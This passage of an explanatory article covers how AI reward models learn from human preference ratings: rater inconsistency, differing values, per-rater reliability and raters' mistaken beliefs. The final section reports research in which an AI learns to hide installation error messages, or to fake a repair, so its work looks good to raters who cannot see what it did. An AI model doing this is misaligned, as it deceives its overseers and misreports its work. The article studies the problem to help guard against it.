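| Cause | Same rater gives different answers | Two raters disagree | Raters choose A after seeing everything |
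|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 42% | 42% | 70% |
| Different values | 0% | 42% | 70% |
| Shared false belief | 42% | 42% | 12% |

### What repeated ratings reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved a general version of the result in the first two columns. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and let each rater have a stable average answer. *Persistent disagreement*, τ, is the variance of these averages across raters. Then

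P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

In the example, τ is 0.84 if raters have different values and zero in the other two cases.

A forced choice can also hide the fact that some raters have no preference. If 40% of raters preferred A and the rest tossed a coin, A would again win 70% of comparisons. Saravanan and colleagues showed that anonymous either/or ratings determine only the average preference. If the same people rate repeatedly, the developer can also measure how much they persistently disagree. If raters can choose "no preference", the developer can also measure what share of them have none. The developer needs both changes to learn all three quantities.

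The theorem assumes that only a rater's stable opinion links their two answers to the same question. A rater who remembers a careless answer and repeats it will seem to have a firm opinion. The method also needs many repeats. τ lies between 0 and 1, and with 64 pairs of repeated answers to one question, its standard error can exceed 0.12. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated ratings that matched their assumptions.

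Human raters can be quite inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same AI answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time would agree with themselves this often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. When the original preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases, which is consistent with choosing at random. The sample is small, but these people disagreed with themselves about as often as different people disagreed with each other in the projects that Freedman and colleagues mention. The tasks differed, so subtracting one rate from the other wouldn't give a valid estimate of τ.

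Some of these raters may have had no settled preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes first checking whether a person's answers change over time, which it takes as a sign that the person has no real attitude. The paper then proposes checking whether the answers change with the framing of the question, which it takes as a sign that the question helped create the preference.

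Many public datasets don't allow such checks because they don't record who gave each rating. HelpSteer2 is one of them, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used each rating's position in the list as a substitute for the rater's identity. Modelling reliability still improved the results, but a rating's position can't show whether one person changed their mind.

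### Giving each rater a noise level

A natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each rater i their own inverse temperature:

P(rater i prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βᵢ(r(a) − r(b))))

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this model to choose, for each question, the rater whose answer should improve the system's reward estimate the most. It assumes that all raters share the same reward function and that the system knows each rater's βᵢ.

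A noisy rater can be more informative than a reliable one, because the noisy rater's mistakes help show how much better one output is than another. This requires the system to know β, which measures how reliably the rater picks the better output.

In simulations with 21 raters, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, the system first asked reliable raters to learn which options were better, then noisier raters to learn how much better they were. After 100 questions, its estimates were more accurate than those of a system that always asked the most reliable rater.

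Freedman and colleagues extended the approach to a system that also decides when to ask and when to act. In their main test, the system recommended conferences to a student and could ask three simulated professors (β = 0, 0.01 and 50) which kinds of paper were more relevant. Across 20 versions of the problem, it earned more reward than procedures that gathered information for a fixed period and then stopped.

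The comparison favored the new system, because the other procedures had to base their estimates on the professor with β = 0.01, who would prefer a paper with a relevance of 8 to one with a relevance of 1 only 52% of the time. In a second, more convincing test, the same system did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. Freedman and colleagues also describe a way to estimate β from ratings. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets β vary with the topic as well as the rater, but focuses on the case where all the values are known.

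Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the rewards and every rater's β together. They allow negative values, for raters who tend to choose the worse option, and fix the scale by normalising the rewards. Their two real datasets have objective answers, so they could measure accuracy:

| Question | Comparisons | Bradley–Terry | With a β for each rater |
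|---|---|---|---|
| Which person is older? | 250,249 | 79.01% | 79.21% |
| Which passage is harder to read? | 11,763 | 68.04% | 69.59% |

The gains are small. In the age dataset, this may be partly because its creators had already removed raters who failed on obvious cases. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as many as 44% of all raters, the ordinary model became much less accurate, and their model's accuracy fell less.

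Which AI output is better often has no objective answer, so a low β may not mean that a rater was careless. If three raters in ten always prefer detailed notes, a model with one shared reward function will give them a negative β, as if they were deliberately choosing the worse notes. A rater who agrees with the majority about accuracy but prefers the opposite tone may get a β near zero, as if they were choosing at random. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also criticises giving each rater a single number that stays the same in every context.

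Allowing negative values also brings back the problem that a reward function and its exact opposite can fit equally well. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that an AI trained on the wrong one would pursue the opposite goal. The developer has to rule this out by making an assumption, such as that most raters are trustworthy. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand emotions, uses a Beta(10, 2) prior for reliability, with a mean of 83%. It warns that the resulting estimates depend on the statistical model and don't independently measure accuracy.

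### When raters want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context includes random error, the rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed.

In one published example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is a minor nuisance to 80% of users, who each lose 1 unit from it, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But users prefer the answer that mentions it in only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how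 much it matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited ratings of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an output wins against the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output. In general the two rankings can differ, and no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons.

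Pairwise comparisons can also hide which groups of raters exist. Suppose that in one population, half of the raters rank three outputs in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. If each person compares only one pair, every comparison splits 50:50 in both populations. Full rankings would show that B is always in the middle in the first population and A in the second. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three outputs.

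To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each output's score with a distribution. In one version, output a has an average utility μₐ and a spread σₐ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that the recorded features explain.

They tested this on a dataset in which some ratings favoured the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings and 0.53 for the two together. A second version, with a more flexible distribution, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets. Both versions detected the mixture, but because their values differ, a single r² is hard to interpret.

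The distributions also allow more cautious choices, because each answer can be scored by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its average utility. On prompts designed to trick an AI into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The flexible version did so 32.1% of the time when it used average utility and 13.4% when it used the bottom 1%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either method, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

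Careless raters and raters with different values can both produce a wide distribution of ratings. Caution can help when ratings vary this much, but it does not show why the raters disagree. To find out, the developer still needs repeated ratings or more information about the raters.

### When raters cannot see what the AI did

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add the rater's beliefs to the formula. If o and o′ are what the rater sees of two pieces of work, and G is the true value of what the AI did, then

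P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])))

The expected values E depend on what the rater believes probably happened. We used the same calculation for the faked repair above.

A system that doesn't account for raters' beliefs learns to produce work that looks good to them. In one of the paper's examples, an AI installs software and can hide error messages. If raters are too trusting when they see no errors, the AI learns to hide the messages. In another example, raters are too suspicious when the log doesn't mention an installation, so the AI learns to produce long logs that they dislike reading.

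Even a developer who knows exactly what raters believe may not be able to infer their values. Let x be the value of a genuine repair and y the value of a faked one, both compared with B. With β = 1, ratings of note A reveal only that

0.71x + 0.29y = 0.84

The true values, x = 2 and y = −2, satisfy this equation, but so does setting both to 0.84, which would mean that raters don't mind if the AI fakes the repair. Even with unlimited ratings of the same note, we couldn't tell which pair of values is correct.

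A different note could determine both x and y. Suppose a vaguer note lowers the raters' probability of a genuine repair to 50%, and they then choose the output with the note over B half the time. This gives a second equation, 0.5x + 0.5y = 0, and only x = 2 and y = −2 satisfy both equations.

Lang and Forré (2025) proved a general version of this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe the AI's behaviour by the features that matter to the rater, and a belief by how strongly the rater thinks each feature is present. Ratings determine the value of every possible behaviour if adding, subtracting and rescaling the raters' beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that can occur.

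Lang and colleagues tested the approach in four simulated cases with known beliefs. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training with the correct beliefs found it in three cases. In one of those three, the ratings did not determine the reward, so they attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when the ratings do determine the reward, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

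Large errors about what raters believe can reverse the conclusion. A developer might wrongly think that note A made raters suspicious, so that they gave a genuine repair a probability of only 29%. The developer would then infer from the same two sets of ratings that a faked repair is worth 2 and a genuine one −2. This explanation fits the ratings exactly as well as the true one. Lang and Forré point out that many models of a rater's beliefs can fit the same feedback, including one that has a single feature, "goodness", and can fit any ratings.

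They therefore suggest using a model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. A covering model can replace the true model if it also passes their test for determining values. They propose building one from the internal features of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

Lang and colleagues mention a more direct remedy, which is to combine cheap ratings based on partial information with expensive ones from people who have seen everything. A few of the expensive ratings can be enough. If raters who inspect both repairs choose A 12% of the time, nine out of ten of them choosing B is about 2,800 times as probable as it would be if they chose A 70% of the time.
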